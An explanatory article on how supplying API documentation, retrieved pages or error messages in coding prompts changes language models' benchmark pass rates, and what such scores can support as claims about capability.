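# Domain knowledge in the prompt as a way of eliciting code generation, and how far it changes measured capability

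## What domain knowledge in a coding prompt is and why it can change a score

A language model writes code using its prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers, and what it learned in training. Many tasks also require domain knowledge, meaning facts, interfaces, conventions or procedures of a field or framework that the task description leaves out. Examples are the name of a function in a particular library and a formula that every specialist knows. Knowledge augmentation adds this material to what the model reads at test time without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The added text can raise a model's score by tens of percentage points, leave it unchanged or lower it.

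Evaluators usually measure coding ability with benchmarks. A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks, each with a statement in ordinary language, often a few lines of starter code, and a batch of tests, which are short programs that call the model's code and check what it does. The model receives the statement and the starter code. The tests stay hidden, so the model cannot write code merely to fit them. A task counts as solved when the code passes every test, and the pass rate is the share of tasks solved. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so many evaluators draw several answers per task and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If n answers to a task include c correct ones, then

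pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. For a single attempt the formula reduces to c/n, so 30 correct answers out of 200 give a pass@1 of 15%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

A pass rate describes a model under particular conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Elicitation means choosing those conditions to bring out what the model can do. Knowledge augmentation, or adding domain knowledge to the prompt, is one such choice, though people disagree about whether the added knowledge reveals an ability or creates one. To measure its effect, the evaluator runs the same tasks twice, once with only the task statement (the bare condition) and once with the domain knowledge added (the augmented condition). The gain is the augmented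 pass rate minus the bare pass rate, in percentage points.

### One task with and without documentation

Seaborn is a Python library for statistical charts. One of them is the violin plot, which shows how data are spread by drawing a smooth outline around them, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how much smoothing goes into the outline. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote a task about this setting for their benchmark *GitChameleon 2.0*. Slightly reworded and shortened, the bare prompt looks like this:

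```
Library: seaborn 0.13.0
Task: Complete custom_violinplot. It should draw columns x and y
of a DataFrame as a violin plot, with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5.
Starter code:
    import seaborn as sns
    def custom_violinplot(data: pd.DataFrame) -> Axes:
```

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered with `sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`. The code failed because, according to the error message, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` have replaced `bw`, which is no longer accepted.

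The model's answer would have been right one version earlier. The seaborn documentation for version 0.12 lists `bw` as an ordinary parameter. The release notes, seaborn's *v0.13.0 (September 2023)*, list `bw` as deprecated, which means that the developers discourage its use and may later remove it. The new signature still includes `bw`, marked as deprecated. The model therefore used a real parameter but broke a rule, enforced by the test, against using outdated ones. The task statement gives the version number and leaves the rest to the programmer's knowledge of seaborn.

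For the augmented condition, an evaluator could put a condensed extract from the seaborn documentation above the same task:

```
Documentation for seaborn.violinplot, version 0.13.0
    bw_method   'scott', 'silverman' or a number: the rule or the
                scale factor that sets the bandwidth. Default 'scott'.
    bw_adjust   A number that multiplies the bandwidth. Default 1.
    bw          Deprecated. Use bw_method and bw_adjust.
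```

[the bare prompt follows, unchanged]
```

The task, the tests and the model are unchanged, but the model can now copy the parameter names from a few lines above instead of recalling them, and `sns.violinplot(data=data, x='x', y='y', bw_adjust=1.5)` follows naturally from the extract. The extract gives the parameters' names and effects, but the model still has to work out which one the task calls for. "Scaled to 1.5" could mean `bw_adjust=1.5`, which enlarges the bandwidth picked by the default rule, or `bw_method=1.5`, which is closer to the old `bw=1.5` because both set the scale factor directly.

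### What evaluators supply, and how it reaches the model

The seaborn extract is API documentation, the reference manual for the functions that a library offers to programmers (its application programming interface, or API). *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the entry for a function into its name, signature (inputs and outputs), description, parameters, related functions and usage examples. An evaluator can supply all or only some of these.

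Expert background is knowledge of the subject rather than of the software. For the violin plot, it might be a paragraph on how bandwidth affects a density estimate; for a simulation task, it might be the governing equation and the usual way to solve it. Framework conventions and procedures concern how people work in a particular codebase or with a particular tool. "Treat deprecated parameters as errors" is a convention, and it would have helped GPT-4o-mini only together with the fact that `bw` is deprecated. A procedure might list, in order, the steps for adding a page to a web application.

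The simplest way to deliver any of this is to paste it into the prompt by hand. With large collections of documents, evaluators often use retrieval instead, an automatic search that picks which documents enter the prompt. The result then depends on two steps. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*, write the probability of producing code c for a request n from a document pool D roughly as

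P(c | D, n) ≈ P(c | Dₙ, n) × P(Dₙ | D, n)

where Dₙ is the handful of documents that the search selects. A poor search and a model that cannot use a good document both lower the product, and the pass rate alone does not separate them. Some evaluators therefore also run the test with target documentation, the document for exactly the API the task needs, as if retrieval were perfect.

A model can also look up the material itself. It then runs as an agent inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions, and may search the web or open a file of project rules, so the score depends partly on whether it looks something up when it needs to. A model that learned the older version of seaborn may not, because `bw` was valid in that version.

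### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

The first studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current systems, but their designs isolate the effect of domain knowledge unusually well.

In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how models handle a company's internal code that the models cannot have seen in training. They took 101 problems for Pandas, a popular Python library for tables, and renamed the interface without changing the logic of the problems, so that `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe`, and individual functions got new names too. The pass@1 of Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, fell from 18.88% to 1.47%, so most of its success on these problems had depended on knowing the names. The drop may overstate the effect of simply not knowing a library, because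 one that so closely resembles Pandas can also lead a model to use the old Pandas names.

In the same year Zhou and colleagues built a general retrieval system, in which a search program ranked documents by similarity to the request and passed the top ten to a code model. For Python they used requests from the question site Stack Overflow, divided so that every test example involved at least one function absent from the training examples. On 100 examples with handwritten tests, documentation raised the pass@1 of CodeT5, a small code model, by 2.85 points. This was a relative gain of 52%, which implies a rise from about 5.5% to a little over 8%. Zhou and colleagues had also trained CodeT5 on prompts that contained documentation, so its gain reflects that training as well as the documents themselves. They could not retrain Codex, and retrieved documents raised its score for textual overlap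 with the reference answers only from 43.16 to 43.47. The correct documents raised it to 50.59. Zhou and colleagues suspect that much of the test material was already in Codex's training data, and that a strong model needs an equally strong search program.

A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Domain-Specific Code Generation* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examined professional software: web development in Go and game development in C++, with three libraries for each. ChatGPT was given the first line of a real function and asked for the body. Its score was on average 51.48% lower than on general-purpose code, often because it misused the libraries. The score rose for all six libraries when the prompt included knowledge such as the sequence of API calls or a description of the function. These scores come from CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the generated code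 resembles the original, not whether it passes tests. Gu and colleagues decided against running the code because the functions depend on so many other parts of the software; in a preliminary trial, ChatGPT had passed the tests on none of 200 samples. The drop is weaker evidence than a fall in pass rate would be, because code can work without resembling the original. The first line of a function in a game engine may also leave far more to guess than the first line of a sorting exercise.

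### Four ways in which added knowledge acts

These experiments and the seaborn case suggest four mechanisms. The same document can act through different mechanisms on different tasks, so the gain for a whole benchmark is a net figure. A gain of zero may mean that the document fixed some tasks and broke others.

Domain knowledge in a prompt can raise a score by supplying a fact the model lacks. The clearest evidence comes from TorchData, a library so new that the models could not have learned it. Zan and colleagues wrote 50 problems for it and gave Codex the name, signature and one-sentence description of each function used in the reference solution. Pass@1 rose from 7.16% to 25.03%. The same kind of help raised it only from 1.47% to 3.58% on a renamed version of Pandas, so a missing fact was not the only obstacle there. In the 2023 follow-up, a later version of Codex rose from 8.08% to 44.10%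 on TorchData and from 3.40% to 15.93% on the renamed Pandas. Stronger models generally gained more from the same information. CodeParrot, a very small model in the 2022 study, gained less than one point on TorchData. A short description of each function is apparently not enough when a program has to combine many of them. On harder TorchData problems adapted from real projects, many of which need more than ten functions, the later Codex rose from 6.12% to only 9.02% with the basic descriptions, but to 15.80% when usage examples were added.

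All these figures are for perfect retrieval, where the prompt contains information about exactly the right functions. This also shows the model which functions to use, which a programmer with a full manual would have to work out alone.

A model may have learned both the old and the new seaborn interface. People wrote code with `bw` for years before version 0.13.0 was released in September 2023, so the model has probably seen more examples of the old interface, and the version number in the prompt may not be enough to make it use the new one. Including the documentation for 0.13.0 makes the model more likely to use the new interface. One wrong answer cannot show whether the model never learned the new parameter names or learned them but still used the old one. Asking it directly what changed in `violinplot` in 0.13.0 would help to distinguish the two.

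**Reminding the model of something it knows.** Zhou and colleagues also tested Codex on Bash, the command language of Unix systems, where an answer consists of a command name and a set of options. Given the request alone, Codex matched the reference answer exactly 8.94% of the time. Adding only the name of the right command raised this to 22.44%. Some of that increase came from giving away part of the answer, but Codex still had to produce the options without any documentation. It evidently knew many more commands than it could connect with the plain-English requests. Adding the manual as well raised the figure to 32.43%, through a mixture of reminders and new facts. Zhou and colleagues think that documentation works partly by connecting the words people use for a goal with the words that appear in code.

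Extra text in the prompt can also distract the model and make its answer worse. One request in the *DocPrompting* tests was to write a table to a file without its column names. The search returned the pages for the right function, `to_csv`, and its counterpart, `read_csv`. CodeT5 mixed the two, calling `to_csv` with `skiprows=1`, an option that belongs to `read_csv`. A newer version of Codex picked the right Bash command 39.01% of the time without documentation and 36.10% with retrieved manual pages.

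Correct documents can also distract a model. Zan and colleagues tested CodeGen, a small open model, on the original Pandas problems, whose library the models had already learned. Adding information about exactly the right functions lowered CodeGen's pass@1 from 14.24% to 11.21%, and adding two automatically retrieved entries instead lowered it to 9.54%. But with ten attempts per problem, the correct information raised the pass rate from 30.71% to 33.59%. Whether the information helped therefore depended on how many attempts the evaluator allowed.

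## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Models with very different abilities can have the same pass rate. Suppose that model A knows the necessary functions for 40% of a set of library tasks and writes a correct program for 80% of those tasks. Model B knows the functions for 80% of the tasks but writes a correct program for only 40% of those. If neither ever guesses a function name correctly, both score 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in the bare condition. Documentation that covers every function the models don't know would raise model A to 80% and model B to 40%.

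Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is an inference about ability rather than a direct measurement of it, and that the inference rests on a theory of what being able to do the task means. The arithmetic above follows one theory from educational testing, in which a task requires several skills and only a test-taker with all of them succeeds, apart from slips and lucky guesses. Most benchmarks average the results, which treats ability as a single quantity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to measure any components separately. For code generation, the obvious components are what a model remembers about a field and what it can do with a text about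 that field.

### Three claims a score can support

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can solve the tasks from memory needs to test it in the bare condition, with web search and local documentation switched off. The score combines recall with programming skill, so the evaluator cannot tell from a failure alone which was missing.

A different claim is that the model can solve the tasks with the material a competent practitioner would have. Testing this requires the augmented condition, and the evaluator has to decide who the practitioner is and what material they would have. Someone drawing a violin plot has the whole seaborn manual, so giving the model only the target documentation is more generous than ordinary practice. The choice of material also affects comparisons with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which human participants receive instructions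 and practice trials while the models receive neither. It is equally uneven to compare a programmer who has the manual open with a model working from memory.

The third claim is about what the model will do in use, where it runs as an agent and must notice that it lacks some knowledge, find it and apply it. The score can be lower than the augmented score, because the agent may never look for the knowledge, or higher, because an agent can run its code and read the error messages. In the seaborn task, the error message would have given an agent enough information to correct the mistake. The score depends on both the model and its harness, and a different harness can change it considerably.

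### What a buyer, a researcher and a safety evaluator need

A company choosing a coding assistant needs a score that shows how well the assistant performs in use. Its programmers will run the assistant in a particular harness, on the company's own code, with whatever documents the company has. Testing the assistant from memory would reveal little about how well it works with a private library. The International Network recommends that test conditions reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invites comments from procurement specialists. In August NIST released a second draft, on how organizations can build evaluations around their own objectives, as ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*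 (2026). For a buyer whose product will paste documentation into every prompt, however, the augmented condition is the condition of use.

Researchers comparing models need one of the other two claims, depending on their question. If they want to know which model has learned more about a field, they should use the bare condition. If they want to know which one programs better, they should give every model the same material, so that differences in memory matter less. Running both conditions would have distinguished models A and B. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same across models, but is less strict about prompts. A model's score on a prompt that suits it badly gives little information about what it could do with a better prompt.

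An evaluator checking for a dangerous capability, such as writing software for cyberattacks, needs a score near the upper bound of what the model can do. If a developer concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous, and releases it, that conclusion has to hold for every user, including one who pastes a manual into the prompt. A developer would be falsely reassured by a test that the model failed only because the prompt left out a function name. Overestimating the capability also causes problems, such as needless restrictions, but an underestimate may be discovered only after someone has done harm.

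The UK's AI Security Institute follows this reasoning in its guidance on dangerous capabilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute's staff prompt models to plan, give them tools such as a command line or internet access, select among several answers, and use agents that revise their own work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in technical skill, computing resources and skill at writing prompts. This suggests testing knowledge augmentation under at least two conditions, one with public documentation to represent a novice, and one with a specialist's briefing to represent an attacker who could write one.

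The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, commits developers who sign it to minimizing the risk of under-elicitation. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and match the tools and surrounding software they expect customers to use with it.

No test can establish a true upper bound, because a better prompt may always exist. Searching for the best prompt can also inflate the score, since an evaluator who tries 50 versions of a documentation extract and reports the highest score has partly selected for luck. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for improving the prompt, and 20–30% that the evaluator must not look at until the final scoring. With a benchmark of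 100 tasks, this leaves about 25 for the final score, each worth about four percentage points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the absolute number of tasks more important.

These bodies do not all define elicitation the same way. The AI Security Institute defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Under the International Network's definition, evaluators seek the level of capability relevant to what they want to measure, which is not always the upper bound. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has an early draft of guidelines under which evaluators correct easily fixable failures during the test itself. A missing fact is easily fixable if the same short text in every prompt would supply it, as with the current date or an explanation of the agent's tools. Lacking a fact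 that only one task requires, or lacking expertise in the subject generally, counts as a real limitation. Evaluators may try to overcome such limitations on practice tasks but should not correct them in the final test. A short note on recent changes to seaborn might therefore qualify as a fix if it were identical in every prompt, but a different extract for each task would not. METR acknowledges that its method overestimates a model's capability if evaluators treat real limitations as fixable, and underestimates it if they treat fixable failures as real limitations.

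### Whether documentation reveals an ability or creates one

METR's rule touches on a real disagreement. The case for treating knowledge augmentation as elicitation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elicitation means changing the conditions of a test, after training, to bring out what a model can do.
2. Knowledge augmentation changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone.
3. With the same weights, a higher score can come only from an ability the model already had.
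4. Knowledge augmentation is therefore elicitation, and the augmented score is the better estimate of the model's ability.

The first premise is close to the AI Security Institute's definition, and the institute's list of techniques includes internet access, which could let a model find any public manual. The second is true by definition. The third draws support from the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models*, a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the idea to language models: factors outside the competence under test can mask it, so a failure does not show that the competence is absent. On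 this view, a forgotten parameter name, like a confusing question, masks the programming ability that the evaluator wants to see.

The objection is that the added text may teach the model something new, so that the augmented score overstates what the model could already do. If an evaluator pasted the complete solution into the prompt, the score would rise with no change to the weights, but nobody would conclude that the model could have solved the task on its own. The third premise therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The model already had some ability that the text put to use, but it may have been the ability to copy or to read a manual, rather than knowledge of the library.

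Whether a missing fact is an outside factor also depends on what the evaluator wants to test. The name `bw_adjust` is incidental to general programming skill, but it is part of knowing seaborn 0.13.0, so if the evaluator is testing that knowledge, a prompt that supplies the name no longer tests whether the model knows it.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that definition, almost every capability the model shows in the augmented condition is latent, even the use of a function written after the model was trained. The definition works for the ability to follow documentation, but not for the facts in the documentation of a new function, because the model's weights cannot already contain them.

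One reply to the objection avoids the question of what was latent. "Capability with these materials" is itself a well-defined quantity. For a model M and materials K, let

R(M, K) = the average, over the tasks, of the chance that M passes when its prompt contains K

With no added material, this is the bare pass rate, written R(M, ∅). *The Master Key Hypothesis* defines a capability in a similar way, as average performance over a range of tasks and prompts. Jo and Wilson treat the context of a prompt as a source of systematic shifts in the score, which more attempts will not average away. Naming K in the claim makes the shift part of the quantity being estimated. An augmented score of 80% is then not an overstatement, as long as nobody reports it as a measure of what the model already knew.

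This reply is enough for a buyer who will supply K anyway, but it is less satisfying for a safety evaluator, who also wants to know how hard the capability would be for other people to obtain. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, whereas a capability that has to be taught requires more information. Before anyone intervenes, the two cases can produce the same score on the bare task.

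Donoway and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Their measure adds up the model's prediction error on each training answer just before it learns from that answer, then subtracts the error the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. The result is the amount of generalizable information that training added to the weights. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the measure can't be applied to knowledge augmentation, but it still matters how much information the prompt supplies. If the model needs only a reminder, almost any user can provide one, and a public manual is only slightly harder to supply. If it needs unpublished expertise, few users could supply it, so the score without it is a better guide to what most users could achieve.

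### Tests for telling the cases apart

The simplest way to test whether a model already had a fact from the documentation is to ask for it directly, such as what changed in `violinplot` in seaborn 0.13.0. The evaluator should ask an open question rather than a yes-or-no one, in a fresh conversation, and repeat it in several wordings, since a single right answer could be a lucky guess. If the model usually answers correctly, it already had the fact, and the documentation probably served as a reminder.

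*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) includes a check of this kind outside programming. The researchers explicitly asked three models for solutions they call non-causal, to verify that the models knew of them. The models complied in 80–87% of cases, with only 30 trials per model. The researchers regard the check as supplementary evidence rather than a general measure of capability.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because answering questions about code is a different task from writing it. The same difficulty arises in research on grammar. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical demands an explicit judgment that has little to do with grammatical competence. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence avoids this demand. An evaluator who can see a code model's probabilities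 can do the same by giving it the first half of the function call and comparing the probabilities of `bw_adjust=1.5` and `bw=1.5` as continuations.

Another test is to supply a hint that leaves out the fact, such as "The bandwidth parameters of this function changed in version 0.13.0. Use the current ones." Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks in the bare condition, 45 with such hints and 70 with documentation, and no task gets worse. Of the 40 tasks that documentation fixed, at least 15 needed no new fact from it, provided the model did not guess. Guessing is a serious possibility, because the hint rules out the model's first choice and parameter names often follow a pattern. The Bash experiment by Zhou and colleagues came close to this design, but their hint was the name of the command, which is part of the answer.

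To rule out recall of an API, an evaluator can invent a small library with new names and unfamiliar behavior, then write documentation and tasks for it. Since the model cannot have seen the library, success with the documentation shows that it can learn an interface by reading. The pass rate without the documentation should be close to zero. If it is not, the names are too easy to guess or the tests are too weak. An invented library is a cleaner test of learning from documentation than a renamed one, such as Zan and colleagues' version of Pandas.

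A test on an invented API measures how well a model uses supplied text, not whether it already knew seaborn. A model can be weak at one without being weak at the other. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) attributes weak recall without documents to gaps in the knowledge a model retained from training, and weak use of evidence spread through a long text to too little training on such texts. If a model answers direct questions badly but does well on the invented library, it lacks facts, and documentation should help it. If it answers direct questions well but does badly on the invented library, even a good manual will probably help little.

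### Domain knowledge and specification

All of this assumes that the missing information is something an expert would know or could look up. Sometimes it is a specification instead, meaning a requirement that no expert could infer from the task. These two constructed tasks each leave something out:

In Task 1, the model must write `days_in_year(y)` for the Gregorian calendar. A hidden test checks that `days_in_year(1900) == 365`, but the prompt leaves out the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

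Task 2:       Write invoice_total(prices), which adds up the prices.
Hidden test:  invoice_total([10, 2.5]) == "EUR 12.50"
Left out:     Return text, with the currency code in front.
```

Task 1 leaves out domain knowledge. Anyone who knows the Gregorian calendar knows the rule for century years, so a model that returns 366 has shown a gap in its knowledge, and withholding the rule is a fair test. Task 2 leaves out a specification. An experienced accountant or programmer would return the number 12.5 and fail, so withholding the format makes the task unfair. METR's guidelines classify a low score for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction as a bug in the task.

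The specification belongs in both conditions. If it appears only in the added material, part of the gain will come from fixing broken tasks. In a benchmark where 20 of 100 tasks have a hidden requirement like the one in task 2, up to 20 points of the gain could come from revealing those requirements rather than from domain knowledge. The seaborn task has a mild form of this problem, because "scaled to 1.5" is ambiguous and a reader can't tell from the manual what the author meant.

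Whether a convention counts as domain knowledge or an unstated requirement depends on who the practitioner is. A rule that all dates in a company's code use Coordinated Universal Time is domain knowledge for an employee with the company handbook, but an unstated requirement for an outsider who has only the task statement. One way to check a task is to ask a competent person to solve it with the statement and the intended materials, but without the tests. If their code fails because of a requirement missing from both the statement and the materials, the task needs a better statement.

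### Matching the wording to the test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the evaluator elicited them is a claim about one test configuration. They audited research papers that evaluated language models in fields including medicine, law and coding. About 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Of the full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. A report on knowledge augmentation should name the model, the material and the number of attempts. If the model fails, "did not solve the tasks under these conditions" is safer than "cannot solve them". The numbers in the table are invented.

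| Claim | Test condition | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it from memory | Bare condition, with no search or local documentation | "Without documentation, the model solved 32% of the tasks at the first attempt." |
| The model can do it with a practitioner's materials | Augmented condition, with the materials named | "With the seaborn 0.13.0 manual in its prompt, the model solved 80% of the tasks at the first attempt." |
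| The model will do it in use | Agent that must find the material itself, in the buyer's harness | "In this harness, with web access, the model solved 61% of tasks from the company's own code in one run each." |
| The score is near the most the model can do | Best of several augmented or agent setups, chosen on separate tasks | "The best of 12 setups solved 85% of the final tasks at the first attempt. A better setup may exist." |
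| The model already had some of the knowledge | Bare and augmented conditions, plus direct questions and hints | "Documentation fixed 40 tasks. A hint without the missing fact was enough for 15 of them." |

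## Supplying API documentation

An evaluator who gives a model a library's documentation has to choose which parts of each page to put in the prompt, and whether to supply the right page directly or have a search program look for it. Either choice can change the score by more than 30 percentage points. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately on their benchmark, CloudAPIBench. The models they tested are now old, but the design still shows the effect of each choice.

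### Which parts of the page to supply

CloudAPIBench has 622 short Python tasks, and each needs one call to a cloud service run by Amazon or Microsoft. The prompt contains the import lines, the variables and a comment describing the next step, and it stops just before the call. To score the answer, Jain and colleagues built a stub for each API, an empty function with the same required and optional arguments, and checked whether Python could match the model's call to it. In simplified form, for a Microsoft function that deletes stored files:

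```
Stub:  def delete_blobs(blobs, delete_snapshots=None): pass

delete_blobs(blobs=names)                   valid
delete_blobs(delete_snapshots="include")    invalid: blobs is missing
delete_blobs(files=names)                   invalid: no such argument
```

A call that deleted the wrong files would also count as valid. The percentages below therefore measure knowledge of the interface and are not pass rates.

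Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the correct documentation page for every task and varied how much of the page they included in the prompt. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name of the API | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description in prose | 79 | 53.22% |
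| Specification (name and list of arguments) | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full page | 685 | 88.75% |

The list of arguments accounted for most of the gain. The full page was 13 times as long as the specification and added less than two points. The scoring explains part of this result, because the stub checks argument names and the specification lists them. The rest of the page might help more on a benchmark that runs the code, as on Zan and colleagues' harder TorchData problems, where usage examples helped more than basic descriptions.

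An evaluator can repeat the comparison for another library by adding information to the prompt in steps. The prompt templates in *LibEvoBench* (2026) start with code alone, then add a redacted description, then the library's version number. Another template gives the API's name and version without the description. If the score jumps at one step, the model was missing the information added at that step.

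### Pasting the right page or searching for it

Search programs often return the wrong page. In Jain and colleagues' system, the model first writes a call from memory, and the keywords in that call become the search query. The model then answers again with the top result in its prompt. To study the effect of bad searches, they fixed the retrieval precision, which here means how often the results include the right page.

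They also sorted the APIs by how often each appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Rare APIs appear at most 10 times and common ones more than 100 times. Adding one page of documentation per task, from a search that was right half the time, raised the share of StarCoder2-3B's calls that were valid from 11.61% to 46.07% on rare APIs but lowered it from 84.39% to 67.32% on common ones. The search had to be right more than 80% of the time before the model did as well on common APIs as it had without documentation.

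GPT-4o, a much stronger model, lost more on common APIs. The same search cut its score on them from 93.66% to 54.63%, though it raised its score on rare APIs from 38.58% to 47.94%. If the right page left each model's score on common APIs unchanged, the wrong page must have reduced GPT-4o's score to about 16% and StarCoder2-3B's to about 50%. One plausible reason for GPT-4o's larger drop is that it is trained to follow instructions, and the added text included an instruction to use the page as a reference.

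GPT-4o's nine-point gain on rare APIs probably understates how much the right page would help, because half the pages it was given were wrong. Its average over all tasks fell from 66.40% to 51.45%, which would suggest that documentation harms the model, but a benchmark of only rare APIs would have shown a benefit.

To support a claim about what a model can do with documentation, the evaluator should paste the target documentation into the prompt. If the claim is about a product that searches for its own pages, the test should include that search. Running both tests shows how many points are lost when the product has to find the documentation itself.

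### Retrieving only when the model needs help

If wrong pages mostly hurt on APIs the model already knows, a system can avoid much of the damage by searching only when the model seems not to know the API. Jain and colleagues tested two rules for this. The simpler one is an index lookup:

1. The model writes the call without documentation.
2. A program looks for the function's name in a list of every function the library offers.
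3. If the name is on the list, the call stands. If not, the program fetches a page and the model tries again.

With this rule, StarCoder2-3B scored 85.37% on common APIs, slightly above its score without documentation. On rare APIs it scored 35.96%, about ten points less than when it was always given a documentation page. The lookup does not catch calls to a real function that is wrong for the task, or calls to the right function with wrong arguments. It would have missed the seaborn error, because `violinplot` exists and only the argument was out of date.

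The other rule uses the model's confidence:

1. The model writes the call, and a program records the probability the model gave to each token of the function's name.
2. The program takes the lowest of these probabilities as the confidence. If the fragments of a name had probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.55, the confidence would be 0.55.
3. If the confidence is below a threshold, the program fetches a page and the model tries again.

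The rule takes the lowest probability instead of the average because one wrong fragment makes the whole name wrong. For StarCoder2-3B, a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best.

Jain and colleagues then combined the rules, using a threshold of 0.8 and fetching a page if either rule required it. GPT-4o's overall score rose to 74.60%, eight points above its score without documentation. The system fetched pages for only 3% of the tasks on common APIs and 51% of those on rare ones. Even on rare APIs, GPT-4o did better with selective retrieval (55.43%) than when it always received a page (47.94%), presumably because wrong pages no longer misled it on tasks it could already solve.

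Selective retrieval makes a better product but complicates testing. The evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities and has to choose the threshold on practice tasks. Models also get different amounts of help. On common APIs, the combined rule fetched a page for 21% of CodeGemma-7B's tasks, about six times GPT-4o's share. Because the score measures the model and the rule together, the evaluator should report how often the rule fetched a page.

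### Documentation compared with error messages

CloudAPIBench doesn't run the model's code, but Misra and colleagues did so for GitChameleon 2.0, the source of the seaborn task. That benchmark has 328 problems on 26 Python libraries, each tied to a specific version released between 2014 and 2023. Most of the models had probably seen these versions in training, so the main difficulty is using the interface of the right version. Hidden tests determine the score, and each problem has one short visible test that a model can use to correct its code.

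The documentation consisted of 536 pages, with one to three relevant to each problem. A search selected three pages to include in the prompt. GPT-4.1's pass rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, although the search found only about half of the relevant pages. Each problem comes with a list of its relevant pages, so an evaluator could supply exactly those and see how many of the remaining failures come from the search.

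The number of documentation pages also mattered. GPT-4o scored 49.1% without documentation, 48.2% with one page and 52.1% with three. Smaller models often gained less. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano improved by four or five points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a smaller model, gained 17, so model size is a poor predictor of the gain.

In another condition, Misra and colleagues supplied no documentation, but when a model failed the visible test, they gave it the error message and let it try again. GPT-4.1 reached 63.4%, five points higher than with documentation. Each score has a standard error of almost three points, so this difference would be weak evidence by itself, but ten other models also did better with error messages than with documentation. The difference was largest for GPT-4.1-nano, which rose from 33.8% to 37.8% with documentation and to 67.7% with error messages.

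A weak model can use an error message but not a documentation page, probably because the message is about the mistake the model has just made. The page covers the whole function, so the model has to work out which parts of its usual code the page contradicts.

The comparison also favors error messages for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. The model gets a second attempt, and only on problems it has failed, so it can hardly lose a problem it had already solved. Documentation changes the prompt for every problem and can make the model fail some it would otherwise have solved. The visible test also targets the behavior that changed between versions, and its error message may contain the answer, as the seaborn message did when it named the two current parameters. Some of the corrections worked only for the visible test. GPT-4.1's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests differed by less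 than a percentage point before the second attempt and by 13 points after it.

A score with documentation therefore measures what the model can do after reading it, while a score with error messages measures what the model can do when it can run its code against a test. The error-message condition is closer to how people use coding agents, but it requires a test that someone has already written.

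Giving an agent web search is not the same as giving it documentation. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems by answering directly, but only 24% to 34%, depending on the search tool, when it ran as an agent that could search the web but not run code. In one problem, a coding assistant had to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, using PyTorch's own version if release 1.10 included one. The assistant searched several times but did not find the line of documentation that would have confirmed whether it did. It wrote its own approximation, which was too inaccurate to pass.

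### Newer results on unfamiliar libraries

*DomAgent* (Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of familiar and unfamiliar APIs, because it gave the same models documentation for both. On DS-1000, a set of questions about seven popular data-science packages, retrieved documentation raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 51.0% to 51.2%. On 776 tasks that involved reading and writing signals in a truck's internal network, a manufacturer's private documentation raised GPT-4o's score from 71.22% to 87.80%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B gained 2 points on DS-1000 and 31 on the truck tasks.

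GPT-4o's 71% without documentation is surprisingly high for a private library. The starting prompts for the truck tasks already included hand-picked examples, and the gain from documentation might be larger without those examples.

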